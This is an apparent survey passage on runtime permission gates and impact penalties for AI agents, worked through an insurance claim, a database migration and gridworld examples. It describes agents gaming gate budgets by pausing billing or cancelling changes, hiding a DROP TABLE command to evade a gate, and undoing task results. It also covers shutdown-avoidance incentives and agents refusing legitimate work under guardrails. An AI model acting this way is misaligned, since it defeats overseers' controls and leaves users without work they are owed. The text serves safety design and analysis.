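*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) gives an example from insurance. A claims agent may approve payments below $5,000 without a senior reviewer, and it approves a claim for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior review. The approval followed the rules when the agent gave it, but paying the claim based on that approval would now break them.

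The proposed remedy is to separate the *approval*, which records that someone made a decision, from an *allowance*, which is current permission to act. When the gate issues an allowance, it records every fact and rule the decision relied on. If any of them changes, the allowance becomes invalid and the gate must decide again. The payment software also checks the allowance immediately before sending the payment, and no new information may enter the record between the check and the payment. In the example, the new estimate invalidates the allowance, so the gate holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. The allowance stays invalid even if the estimate later returns to $4,800.

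Bhadane and colleagues tried this on 42 scripted cases, 15 of which contained an approval that later events made invalid. A gate that never rechecked its decisions acted on all 15. The new gate stopped 14 of those actions. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the action had gone out but before it took effect, so the gate could only arrange compensation. Because the researchers wrote the cases themselves and compared the new gate with one that could not recheck, the results confirm that the mechanism works as designed but not that it is better than a simpler gate. A gate that applied the $5,000 rule again just before payment would also have caught the higher estimate.

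Rechecking made more work for people, raising the number of proposed actions sent to a person from 5 of 43 to 14. One of the additional holds was unnecessary, because the amount had changed but stayed within the same approval limit. The number of holds depends on which changes the gate treats as relevant. In a separate set of five cases full of irrelevant events, a version that reacted to any change repeated its decision 74 times, while the version that tracked only the recorded facts never did. But if the gate fails to record a fact that mattered, it will keep an allowance it should have cancelled. It also can't react to a new estimate that nobody has entered yet.

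Other gates use similar checks. In *Faramesh* (2026), a person's approval only updates the record, and the gate then evaluates the action again in the current state before deciding whether to release it. EffectMatch cancels approval to pay an invoice if the company blocks the vendor before the payment, and each approval works only once. Single use matters if the agent can adapt, because an agent rewarded for settled claims could gain by collecting approvals while the estimates are low and using them after the estimates have risen.

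The problem arises even without slow decisions by people. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 realistic agent tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something in one step and rely on it in a later one, so a change in between could make it act on outdated information. In the messaging tasks, combining the two steps into one tool reduced the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds. That helps when software makes the decision, but a person approving an action may take minutes or days, so the gate has to check again after the approval.

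Locks can keep a decision valid until the agent acts, but they make other people wait. Databases often use *optimistic concurrency control* instead, which lets everyone keep editing. As *Global Coherence* (2026) describes it, the system records the version of everything a proposal depended on and applies the change only if all those versions are still current. If a colleague has edited any of that data, the agent has to start again with the new data. This protects the colleague's work, but on a very busy table the agent may have to start again many times.

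*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents for such checks and found that only Claude Code's own file-writing tool rejected a change based on an outdated reading of the file. Writing through the command line could overwrite someone else's edit in all three. Still, the other person's edit survived in all 99 valid runs with real models, because the model reread the file or only added to the end. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it depends on the model's habits.

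In the database move, the most dangerous approval is for deleting the old table. Suppose the gate compares the two tables at 9:15 and finds a copy of every record, and two managers approve the deletion. Five minutes later, staff correct the 25 addresses. If the agent deletes the old table at 9:50, relying on the 9:15 comparison, the corrections are lost, so the gate has to compare the tables again just before the deletion. Someone could still make a correction between that comparison and the deletion, so the gate should lock the old table before comparing and keep it locked until the agent deletes it. Staff would then have to wait for seconds instead of a whole morning.

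## When refusing an action does harm

The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines both treat doing nothing as harmless. Refusing an action at a gate relies on the same assumption, that the world will be safer without the action. This is usually true for a cleaning robot or for an agent that has not yet started work, but it can be badly wrong when the agent is controlling something already moving or has left a task half finished.

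### Cars that cannot simply stop

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a motorway, where the car will probably crash if the agent does nothing. The problem is worst for the stepwise inaction baseline, because every comparison starts with the car already moving. The inaction baseline can also fail, for instance if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

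A crash also makes a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent loses no reward if it spills the coffee by driving roughly. An attainable utility penalty would add another error because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. A driver can do far more with an intact car than with a wrecked one, so the agent would lose reward for staying on the road.

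Comparing the agent with a car that follows the road would solve both problems, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe policy for each task, though this takes time and is not always feasible. They consider how to choose a safe baseline for continuous control an open problem.

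### The two jobs of a default

An impact penalty uses its baseline only for comparison. Chen's gate compares actions with a safe default, and it also runs that default when it refuses an action. A bad default can therefore make the charge for other actions too low, and it can also do harm when it runs.

Both can happen in the database move. The agent pauses billing at 9:30 and asks to switch the website at 9:40. If the gate refuses the request, the website keeps working on the old database, but billing stays off. If nobody notices before the nightly job, customers receive no bills.

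Suppose, with invented numbers, that a night without billing costs the company 800, that switching without the 25 corrected addresses costs 300, and that the gate has 200 left in its budget. The charge for the switch, which is the extra loss the gate predicts compared with a refusal, depends on what the gate expects the agent to do next:

| What the gate expects | Loss after the switch | Loss after a refusal | Charge | Decision |
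|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent resumes billing either way | 300 | 0 | 300 | refuse |
| The agent resumes billing only after a successful switch | 300 | 800 | 0 | allow |

If the gate wrongly predicts that the agent will resume billing either way, it refuses the switch and the company loses 800. If it correctly predicts that a refused agent will leave billing off, it allows the switch without penalty and the company loses 300. As in the spilled coffee example, a very bad default hides a real loss. Resuming billing and postponing the switch would be best, but the gate never evaluates that option.

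The free switch could also give the agent a reason to pause billing first. If billing were still running, a refusal would cost nothing and the charge for the switch would be 300. Pausing billing reduces that charge to zero. If a developer trained agents behind such a gate and rewarded them for completed moves, the agents might learn to make refusals expensive.

Chen's guarantee covers only the actions that the gate allows, so it does not limit the 800. Chen says explicitly that the guarantee does not show that outcomes improve. One reason is that an action may have no safer substitute, so the only alternative is to refuse it.

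### Seven classes of action and their defaults

Chen's gate chooses a default by sorting each action into one of seven classes. It bases the class on a fixed description of the tool and ignores the model's account of what the action does.

| Class | What the action does | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | changes nothing | count rows | run the action |
| Additive write | only adds data | insert a row | run the action |
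| Modifying write | changes data in a way that can be reversed | update a row | dry run: record what would change without changing it |
| Destructive | removes data for good | drop a table | log the proposed operation |
| Small payment | commits money up to a fixed cap | issue a coupon | run the action |
| Large payment | commits money above the cap | issue a large refund | draft it for a person to approve |
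| External commitment | binds an outside party | email a customer | refer it to a person and pause the agent |

Some actions fit several classes. For example, a bank transfer that also notifies the supplier counts as an external commitment, because the company can't withdraw on its own from an obligation to an outsider. The cap on small payments does not rise with the remaining budget, because otherwise large refunds could count as small payments at a company with a large budget.

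In three of the classes, the default is the action itself, so the gate runs it without a penalty. In the other four, the default records the action the agent attempted. A person can review the record later, but the gate may not notify anyone of the refusal. In Chen's live trial, one version of the gate referred refused destructive actions to a person. The three models triggered between 1.8 and 3.0 referrals per run when the task was to retire a table. They triggered none when the task was to clear old rows, because the gate classed that as a modifying write and substituted a dry run.

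Switching the website would probably also be a modifying write, since the agent can change the setting back. A refusal would then record the proposed switch, but nobody would learn that billing was off. Referring the switch to a person would be better, but only if that person answers before the nightly job runs.

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) does not let the operator choose the default after seeing the charge, because a riskier default makes the charge smaller. In the earlier example, deleting the old customer table had a charge of about 551 when the default was logging a proposal. An operator free to choose might instead use another risky action as the default, such as emptying the table. If emptying the table had a risk of 500, the charge for the deletion would fall to about 51. Chen lists this among five ways an operator could exploit the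 gate. The company that runs the agent has an incentive to do this even if the agent takes no account of the gate.

A default that depends only on the class of an action can't account for a half-finished task. A dry run, for example, would leave the billing job paused. Chen's general definition allows the default to depend on what has happened so far, so the company could specify in advance that a refusal during the move also restarts billing. Someone would still have to foresee each dangerous intermediate state, which is similar to listing every vase an agent shouldn't break.

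### Refusing before the task begins

It would be safer to refuse the move before the agent pauses billing. A budget tends to refuse it afterward, because the early steps use up some of the budget and leave less for later ones.

Chen's rule for payments avoids this. When an agent divides one payment into several, the gate calculates the charge for the whole bundle before any of them runs. In one test, ten $50 coupons had a combined charge of 675, which exceeded the budget of 500, so the gate released none of them. Chen introduced the rule to stop agents from splitting large payments, but a gate could also use it to treat pausing billing, switching the website and resuming billing as one bundle. The deletion could stay outside the bundle, since refusing it would only leave an extra copy of the data.

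EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues built to compare actual changes with approved ones, runs no steps if it finds an obstacle before the plan starts. If a step fails later, EffectMatch keeps the completed steps and stops the failed step and every step that depends on it. The researchers tested this in 540 normal and interrupted runs and saw the same behavior in a separate customer-migration task.

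In the database move, this rule would prevent the agent from deleting the old table after a failed switch. But it would also keep billing off if the plan made resuming billing depend on the switch, so the plan would have to specify that billing resumes whether or not the switch succeeds. Even then, a check at the start cannot prevent every late refusal, because staff can change the data while the agent is working.

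### A guardrail that corrects actions

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one instead of blocking it. The designer first defines a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. For a shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a state is then:

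V(s) = max over π of [min over t of ℓ(sₜ)]

V is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does everything it can to avoid failure. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

Suppose a car is 20 metres from an obstacle. If it turns now, it will pass with 2 metres to spare. If it goes straight for one more step, it will still be 10 metres away but too close to turn in time. A guardrail that checks only the next state would allow the car to go straight, while one that uses V would make it turn now.

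Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to estimate the value of each action from a text description. It learned from the results of its actions in a simulator, using this rule:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min[ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the state after action a, and γ is again a discount factor. The minimum limits an action's value to that of the worst moment that follows it, even if the guardrail acts as well as possible afterwards. In use, the agent's action runs if its estimated value is positive; otherwise the guardrail substitutes its own.

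In the driving test, the model could steer left, steer right or go straight, but it could not brake, so refusing to act was not a safe option. The researchers compared several ways of choosing the steering:

| Who chooses the steering | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal guardrail with full knowledge of the simulation | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted guardrail, trained on the ideal one's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
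| Recovery guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted guardrail, trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The short-sighted guardrails learned from a separate verdict on each action. With accurate verdicts, the short-sighted guardrail reached 81.9%, so most of the gap between 77.3% and 44.4% comes from the language model's poor judgements rather than from the benefit of learning from whole sequences. The recovery guardrail's advantage is that it needs only a simulator, not an ideal guardrail to copy. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may steer much better.

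These figures show how well each guardrail steered when it made every choice. Pandya and colleagues also had guardrails supervise other language models and step in only when they detected danger. The recovery guardrail had the highest success rate with every model. A guardrail that simply stopped had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the car could crash. Its success rate was no higher than with no guardrail. Someone testing a permission gate could be misled in the same way if they counted every refused action as safe, even when the refusal left billing off.

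Adding a way to recover did not help much when the monitor checked only one step ahead, because its warnings came too late. The recovery guardrail also overestimated how often it could recover, detecting only 56% of the actions from which its own steering then failed to recover.

In a shopping test, the guardrail had to bring a cart below $50 before a fixed checkout, so doing nothing meant overspending. It succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o. The model the guardrail was trained from succeeded with five, which is a small difference given so few carts.

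In the last test, the guardrail gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver instead of taking direct control. The advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who followed only urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering choice in advance, so this mainly tested whether its advice could persuade the driver.

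Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reliable simulator and a fixed definition of failure, which many agent tasks lack. Billing is an easier case. The margin could be the time left before the nightly job minus the time needed to restart billing, and the gate could restart it when the margin became small. The gate would not need a trained model, but it would need permission to change the system, so its mistakes could do direct damage.

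### When agents have to stop midway

An agent that meets a restriction may abandon more of its task than necessary. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) gave 100 coding tasks to Claude Code running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task contained one unsafe, impossible or ambiguous step among legitimate ones. The agent attempted every task three times without guardrails and three times with them. The guardrails were written instructions, which could not block an action.

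The guardrails reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7% and raised the share of fully successful runs from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of the runs with guardrails, and in none of the others. The reviewers attributed a loss of legitimate work to the guardrails in 55 of the 300 runs, and in 29 of those the guardrails had also prevented a harmful action. The reviewers could see which runs had guardrails, and this may have influenced their judgements.

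Davidovich and colleagues found almost no increase in early stopping when restrictions appeared to agents as error messages. The form of the restriction might explain the difference, but the two studies also used different agents and tasks.

Continuing can also do harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents whose code failed after some of its changes had already taken effect. The agents normally rewrote the code and carried on. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting the sample to represent all the recorded failures, the researchers estimated that 24.6% led to such harm (range 15.6% to 34.4%). In 20 of the 30 cases the agent repeated an earlier effect, in four it deleted users' data, and in six it made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product.

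Programming errors caused these interruptions, not refusals, and nearly all of the cases came from one simulated shopping application. But a gate that refuses the third of five actions also leaves the first two in place, and the agent must work out what remains to be done. A gate can make this easier by reporting exactly which actions ran. Trofimov and Novikov also mention holding back all changes until the whole code block succeeds, but they did not test this. It would work for changes within one database, but not for a message that the agent must send before it can continue.

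Researchers disagree about what an interrupted agent should do. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent should stop immediately if it discovers mid-task that continuing would cause unforeseen harm. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) instead recommends finishing every step that is still safe, refusing the one that conflicts with a rule, and reporting that the task cannot be completed. In the database move, stopping immediately would leave billing off, while finishing the safe steps would turn it back on if the gate allowed the restart. The agent would have to recheck whether each remaining step is safe, because deleting the old table no longer is if the website still uses it.

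Finding another route can also be the wrong response. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that pays a refund but then fails to send the confirmation email. One system silently skips the confirmation, so the customer never hears about the refund. The proposed system sends a text message instead. That is sensible if the email service is down, but if a gate had refused to let the agent contact the customer, a text message would get around the refusal. In that case, the agent should tell the user that the customer has not heard about the refund.

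Developers could discourage this kind of honest stop by rewarding only completed tasks. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) notes that stopping and reporting a denied permission may be appropriate even when the task fails. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) records a handover to a person as an outcome separate from both failure and completion. Developers who train agents with a permission gate could make the same distinction and reward an agent for restarting billing and asking for help.

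## Undoing and compensating for earlier effects

Resuming the paused billing job repairs a side effect, whereas switching the website back to the old database would undo the task. Both actions bring the world closer to how it would be if the agent had done nothing, so an agent penalised against the inaction baseline can gain from either. Designers of a gate with an impact budget must similarly decide whether an agent that reverses a change should get back the budget it used to make it.

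### The vase experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested offsetting in a gridworld called Vase, where a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses nothing for moving, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to remove the vase and then stay put. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98 out of 1.

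With the inaction baseline, many penalised agents took the vase off the belt, collected the 50 points and then put it back on the belt, where it broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the agent needs four steps to put the vase back and let it break, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the unreachability of the broken vase is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.04. This deviation is small, but the agent gets no reward for keeping the vase whole, so even a small penalty makes breaking it worthwhile.

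The outcome depended on whether the measure discounted distant states and whether it counted gains as well as losses:

| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Counts losses only | Counts gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.99 | puts the vase back | puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1 | leaves it off | puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, γ = 0.99 | mixed | puts the vase back |

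The unreachability measure led to offsetting with γ = 0.99 but not with γ = 1. When γ is 1, rescuing the vase incurs no penalty because the agent can still break it later, so there is nothing to offset. A measure that counts gains still penalises the rescue, because more states are reachable with a whole vase than with a broken one. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that attainable utility gave mixed results because training had not fully converged.

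No measure led to offsetting when paired with the starting-state baseline, because the vase was whole at the start. The stepwise inaction baseline also prevented offsetting every time. Once the vase is off the belt, the next comparison starts from that state, so putting the vase back would count as a new effect. The researchers therefore preferred the stepwise baseline.

Krakovna later said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that agents in the first version of Vase kept moving the vase on and off the belt to earn the reward repeatedly. The researchers stopped this by making a returned vase move ahead of the agent, so the agent could never catch it again. Krakovna came to see the reward as badly designed because the agent receives it for removing the vase rather than for the vase being whole.

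### The front door

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to offset what it has done. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. With a rollout to predict later effects, the agent pays for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is simply what will happen if the agent does nothing next, so it loses nothing more by walking away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broken vase counts as a deviation of 5 and λ is 1. The total penalty is then:

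| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 5 | 5 or more |
| Inaction | 5 | 0 |

Closing the door can incur a penalty of more than 5 under the stepwise baseline because saving the vase departs from what would happen by default. The inaction baseline compares the house with one whose door never opened, so closing the door removes the penalty.

This example led Krakovna and colleagues to recommend the inaction baseline in 2020, reversing their earlier preference. Their new method rewards an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only to the extent that an idle agent could also complete them. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Their experiments tested for side effects and interference but not for offsetting, so the case for switching baselines rests on the worked door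 example.

### Telling wanted from unwanted offsetting

According to Krakovna and colleagues, offsetting an effect is desirable unless the effect is part of the task. Lindner and colleagues distinguish *instrumental* steps, which only help the agent complete the task, from consequences of completing it. The agent may undo opening the door, which is instrumental, but should not undo the vase staying whole, which is a consequence of the rescue. In the database move, pausing billing is instrumental, and customers using the new database is a consequence.

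Lindner and colleagues suggest identifying a task's consequences with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. If the task has a distinct goal state, its consequences are the states that the goal state causes. A suitable baseline would prevent the agent from interfering with those states but let it offset any others. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a goal state.

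A causal graph alone can't always show which effects an agent should undo. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, gave the example of an agent that builds a nuclear power plant that causes some pollution. The agent should clean up the pollution, but if the finished plant causes it, the pollution is a child of the goal in the graph, just as the electricity is. Krakovna replied that the pollution is not an intended effect, and that distinguishing it from the electricity may require information about what people want.

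The database move has the opposite problem. The copied records are a cause of the working website rather than a consequence of it, so the rule seems to let the agent delete them afterwards, which would break the website. The agent also has to know which of its earlier steps the result still depends on.

### Rewarding the completed state

Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that it protects the result. In Vase, the agent would earn 1 point for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of 50 points once for taking it off the belt. The agent would then lose 1 point per step if it put the vase back, so it keeps the vase safe as long as the penalty for having rescued it is smaller than that loss. It also gains nothing by moving the vase on and off the belt.

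Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- **The completed state can have side effects of its own.** A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore those effects. Suppose the agent earns 10 points an hour while the website runs on the new database and loses 4 points an hour because 25 addresses are wrong. It would leave the website there even if switching back were the only way to correct them.
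- **Some tasks are never complete.** An agent that runs a chemical plant earns reward as long as the plant produces, and no single state marks the end of its work.
- **The agent gains a reason to prevent its own shutdown.** If it earns 50 points once, switching it off after the rescue costs it nothing. If it earns 1 point per step, switching it off with 15 steps left costs it 15 points.

Filan also doubted that designers could write such a reward for ambitious tasks. The point of a cure for cancer is that people live longer and do things with the extra years, but an agent might technically produce a cure that nobody could use. Krakovna was unsure how to solve this.

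Another option is to restart the baseline when the agent completes the task, so that later comparisons begin with the rescued vase. Krakovna mentioned this on AXRP but called it "a bit hacky". It would also go wrong in the database move if the agent received its reward for switching the website. Billing is still off at that moment, so the new baseline would include a paused billing job, and resuming it would count as a deviation. The designer would have to withhold the reward until billing was running again. In 2021, Krakovna and, separately, Lindner and colleagues described offsetting as an unsolved problem.

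### Three ways to account for undoing at a gate

A gate does not reward an agent for keeping the world as it would be without the agent, so the agent has no general reason to put the vase back. But the incentive can return if the gate has a budget and restores part of it when the agent reverses a change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent starts with a budget of 1,000. Pausing billing costs 200, switching the website costs 300 and deleting the old table costs 600. The gate could credit every reversal in full, credit none, or credit only the restorations that the company named before the task began. In this example, the company has named only the resumption of billing. The table shows the budget left after each step:

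| Step | Full credit | No credit | Named restorations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause billing | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Switch the website | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Resume billing | 700 | 500 | 700 |
| Delete the old table | 100 | refused, 500 left | 100 |
| Restore the old table | 700 | nothing to restore | 100 |

Without credit, the 200 for the pause counts against the agent permanently, even though the pause is over, so the gate blocks the deletion. This is wrong if the company's privacy policy forbids a second copy, but it happens to be right if the company wants to keep the old table as a backup.

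Full credit creates a more serious problem at the first company. The agent can delete the table, report that the job is done, and then restore the table to regain 600 for other work. Like the agents in Vase, it would be undoing what the task was meant to achieve after being rewarded for it. The credit would also be too large if the agent restored the table from a copy that lacked the 25 corrected addresses.

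The second company would welcome the agent restoring a table that the agent had deleted by mistake. A rule that credits restorations named on a list can reflect this difference, because each company writes its own list.

Refusing all credit removes the incentive to restore the table, but does not stop an agent that proposes restoring it for another reason. Restoring a table mostly adds data, which Chen's gate allows without penalty, so the gate would probably let the first company's agent bring back the forbidden copy.

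### Making and cancelling changes

With full credit, an agent can make and cancel the same change any number of times. Each cycle leaves the budget where it was, but harm can happen before the change is cancelled. Suppose each pause in billing has an independent 2% chance of making an urgent invoice late. Without credit, a budget of 1,000 allows five pauses, and the chance of at least one late invoice is about 10%. With full credit, the agent could pause billing 50 times, which would raise the chance to 64%.

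An agent could even increase its budget if the gate credited it for the risk that a reversal removes. The gate might charge 200 for pausing billing in the morning, because there is plenty of time to restart it. Resuming it minutes before the nightly job might remove a risk of 750. The agent would finish with 1,550 by creating a danger and waiting for it to grow. The early Vase agents earned points similarly, by putting the vase back in danger to rescue it again. Limiting the credit to the original charge would prevent this, but would still allow the 50 pauses.

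Chen's gate gives no credit for reducing risk, which rules out both strategies. Chen presents this as a convention, but the guarantee that the budget limits total charges depends on it. Let B₀ be the starting budget, B_end the budget at the end and K the total credit that a gate gives back. Then:

total charges = B₀ − B_end + K

Without credit, K is zero, so the total cannot exceed B₀. With full credit, repeated pauses can make K arbitrarily large. If the gate limits each credit to the original charge, the budget still caps the total charge for the changes in place at any one time, but it no longer caps the risk the agent takes over the whole task.

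Chen lists five ways for an operator to exploit the gate, but making and then cancelling changes is not one of them. In one proof, Chen describes actions that reduce exposure as "of formal rather than strategic interest". That is reasonable as long as undoing a change earns the operator nothing. But the same proof bases the operator's final payment on total exposure and lets reductions lower that total. Chen's worked example charges half of all refunds, so at that rate, issuing $400 in refunds would cost the operator 200. If the operator could reverse the refunds and count the reversal, it would pay nothing.

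Chen also does not return budget when an allowed action does less harm than the gate charged for. In one set of runs, the gate's average charge was about 7,131, while a destructive action caused a loss of about 1,350. The gate records the difference so that an insurer can use it to set later prices, but the agent cannot spend it.

Returning the unused amount would reward luck. If the gate deducted 600 from the budget for a risky deletion and restored it whenever nothing went wrong, the agent could keep deleting tables until a deletion did damage. Chen accepts that keeping the deduction may use up the budget before actual losses reach its total.

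Chen's live trial does not show whether language models would cancel changes to regain budget. The gate gave no credit for cancelled changes, and Chen counted proposals after a refusal, not reversals. The agents in Vase learned to offset over thousands of training episodes, so a model working under a budget for the first time may not behave the same way. The risk of offsetting is greater if a developer trains a model behind a gate that gives credit. Researchers could test for it by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without credit, and comparing how many changes they make and then cancel.

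### Making repairs possible without rewarding them

Listing in advance what the agent should restore takes the same judgement as testing whether offsetting is wanted, since someone has to know that billing must be restored and whether the table must stay deleted. But the list is easier to write than a reward for the completed state, and it avoids two of Lindner and colleagues' objections. It can cover single changes within a task that has no end, and a one-time credit does not give the agent a continuing reward that it would lose if someone switched it off.

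The company would still need to limit each entry. For example, it could return 200 for resuming billing only once per task, and only if the agent does so within an hour and the gate confirms that the job is running. Without the once-per-task limit, the agent could go back to pausing and resuming.

The gate can get nearly the same result without ever raising the budget, by guaranteeing the repair before it sets the charge. If ordinary software will restart billing after an hour whatever the agent does, pausing it is much less risky, and the gate might charge 20 instead of 200. The budget would then fall from 1,000 to 980 after the pause, to 680 after the switch and to 80 after the deletion. The agent could finish the first company's task, and Chen's guarantee would still hold. The gate should not also give a credit when billing resumes, because the lower charge already accounts for the restart.

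An agent also needs to be able to make repairs after it has used up its budget. Under Chen's rule, repairs that reduce risk normally use none of the budget, but this depends on whether the gate adds its safety margin before or after it raises negative values to zero. Suppose resuming billing would reduce the expected loss by 800 and the safety margin is 49. If the gate adds the margin first, it gets −751, raises that to zero, and deducts nothing. If it raises −800 to zero first and then adds the margin, it deducts 49, so an agent with 40 left in its budget could not turn billing back on.

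## Delayed effects and large effects built from small steps

If an agent pauses the billing job at 9:30, the harm comes only that night, when the job is still off and customers don't receive their invoices. A gate that compares only the states just before and just after each action would record one changed setting. It would also misjudge an agent that deletes 40,000 records a hundred at a time, because each batch is small.

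Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the delay with a vase and a conveyor belt. An agent puts a vase on the moving belt, and at the next step the vase is still whole, so the stepwise inaction baseline shows no damage. When the vase later falls off the end, it would break even if the agent skipped its latest action. The baseline therefore also includes the broken vase, and the agent never loses reward for it.

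### How rollouts reveal later effects

The usual remedy is a rollout, which simulates what happens after the action. With the stepwise baseline it works like this:

1. Start one simulation from the state the agent's action produced, and another from the state that doing nothing would have produced.
2. Let the agent do nothing in both simulations from then on.
3. Compare the two simulations at every later step.
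4. Combine the differences into one number, giving later steps less weight.

Let V(s) be the value that the deviation measure assigns to a state, such as how well the agent could still achieve some goal. Krakovna and colleagues replace it with a *rollout value*:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state k steps into the rollout that starts from s, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the result on the same scale as V. Suppose V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and γ is 0.9. The vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. If the agent had left the vase alone, the rollout value would be 1. With the vase on the belt, it is 0.1 · (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The difference between the rollout values is 0.81, whereas comparing the present states gives 0.

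Turner and colleagues used a simpler version that compares the two rollouts at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses anything that happens after that step. But weighting every step also has a weakness, because a distant harm may get almost no weight. If each step lasts a minute and the billing job runs at 2:00 the next morning, the first missed invoice is 990 steps away. Its weight is about 0.00005 with γ = 0.99 and 0.91 with γ = 0.9999. With the lower setting, a penalised agent would gain by choosing actions whose harm arrives late.

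At a gate with no rollout, an agent could get a similar advantage by scheduling a deletion for midnight. The proposed action only adds an entry to a schedule, and Chen's gate normally allows additions without a penalty. Chen tested a related way to hide a deletion, in which the agent sends a DROP TABLE command through a tool that passes raw text to the database. When the gate classed this as an ordinary external message, it assigned a penalty of 230 instead of 1,000 and let the command run, because the budget was 500. After Chen made the gate read the command inside the message, it assigned the penalty of 1,000 and refused. A gate would have to inspect scheduled commands in the same way.

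### Predicting what the agent will do next

It is odd to assume that an agent in the middle of a task will do nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but does not let the agent prepare to land, so a safe jump looks like a fall. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

Pausing billing is a jump of this kind, because it is safe only if someone resumes the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a night without billing costs 800, that the agent forgets to resume it in 5% of moves, and that the safe default costs nothing. With Chen's formula for severe losses and γ set to 0.005, the charge for the pause depends heavily on the assumed continuation:

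| Assumed behaviour after the pause | Charge | Decision with a budget of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing more | 800 | refuse |
| The agent behaves as it usually does | 261 | allow |
| Someone makes the best possible repair | 0 | allow |

Chen fixes one continuation policy in advance and states that the charge has no uniquely correct value, since it depends on the continuation, the default, the risk formula, the budget boundary and the model of the environment. Chen's definition of irreversible exposure makes the best-repair assumption: it counts a loss only if no permitted continuation could remove it completely. That is a reasonable test of whether a harm is permanent, but under it, pausing billing would incur no charge, however likely the agent was to forget to resume it.

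Simulating the agent's usual behaviour leaves a gap, though it seems the most accurate choice. If the gate sets a low penalty because the simulation shows the agent resuming billing, but the agent never does, the gate has no later action to penalise. An impact penalty with the stepwise baseline has the same gap, because when the time comes to resume billing, doing nothing matches the baseline exactly and incurs no penalty.

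For an agent that doesn't take the gate into account, this only makes some decisions wrong. But if a developer rewards agents for finishing moves quickly behind such a gate, the agents could learn to skip the repairs that kept the measured impact of their earlier actions low. An automatic restart prevents this, because the low measurement then no longer depends on what the agent does.

### Charging in advance or leaving a reason to repair

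With a rollout that assumes inaction, the agent is penalized for harm it sets in motion, but the whole penalty applies when it acts. Once penalized for a missed night of billing, an agent gains nothing by turning billing back on, just as the agent that leaves the front door open gains nothing by closing it.

Krakovna described this in 2020 as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including the incentive to cancel a harm before it happens. The inaction baseline keeps both that incentive and the incentive to undo the task.

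Chen's gate is on the stepwise side of this trade-off because it deducts from the budget in advance and restores nothing when the agent makes a repair. This matters less at a gate than under a penalty, since an agent that resumes billing because the user asked for a working system doesn't need the added motive of regaining budget. The more likely problem is that the deduction leaves too little budget for a later action the company wants.

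### One large deletion or 400 small ones

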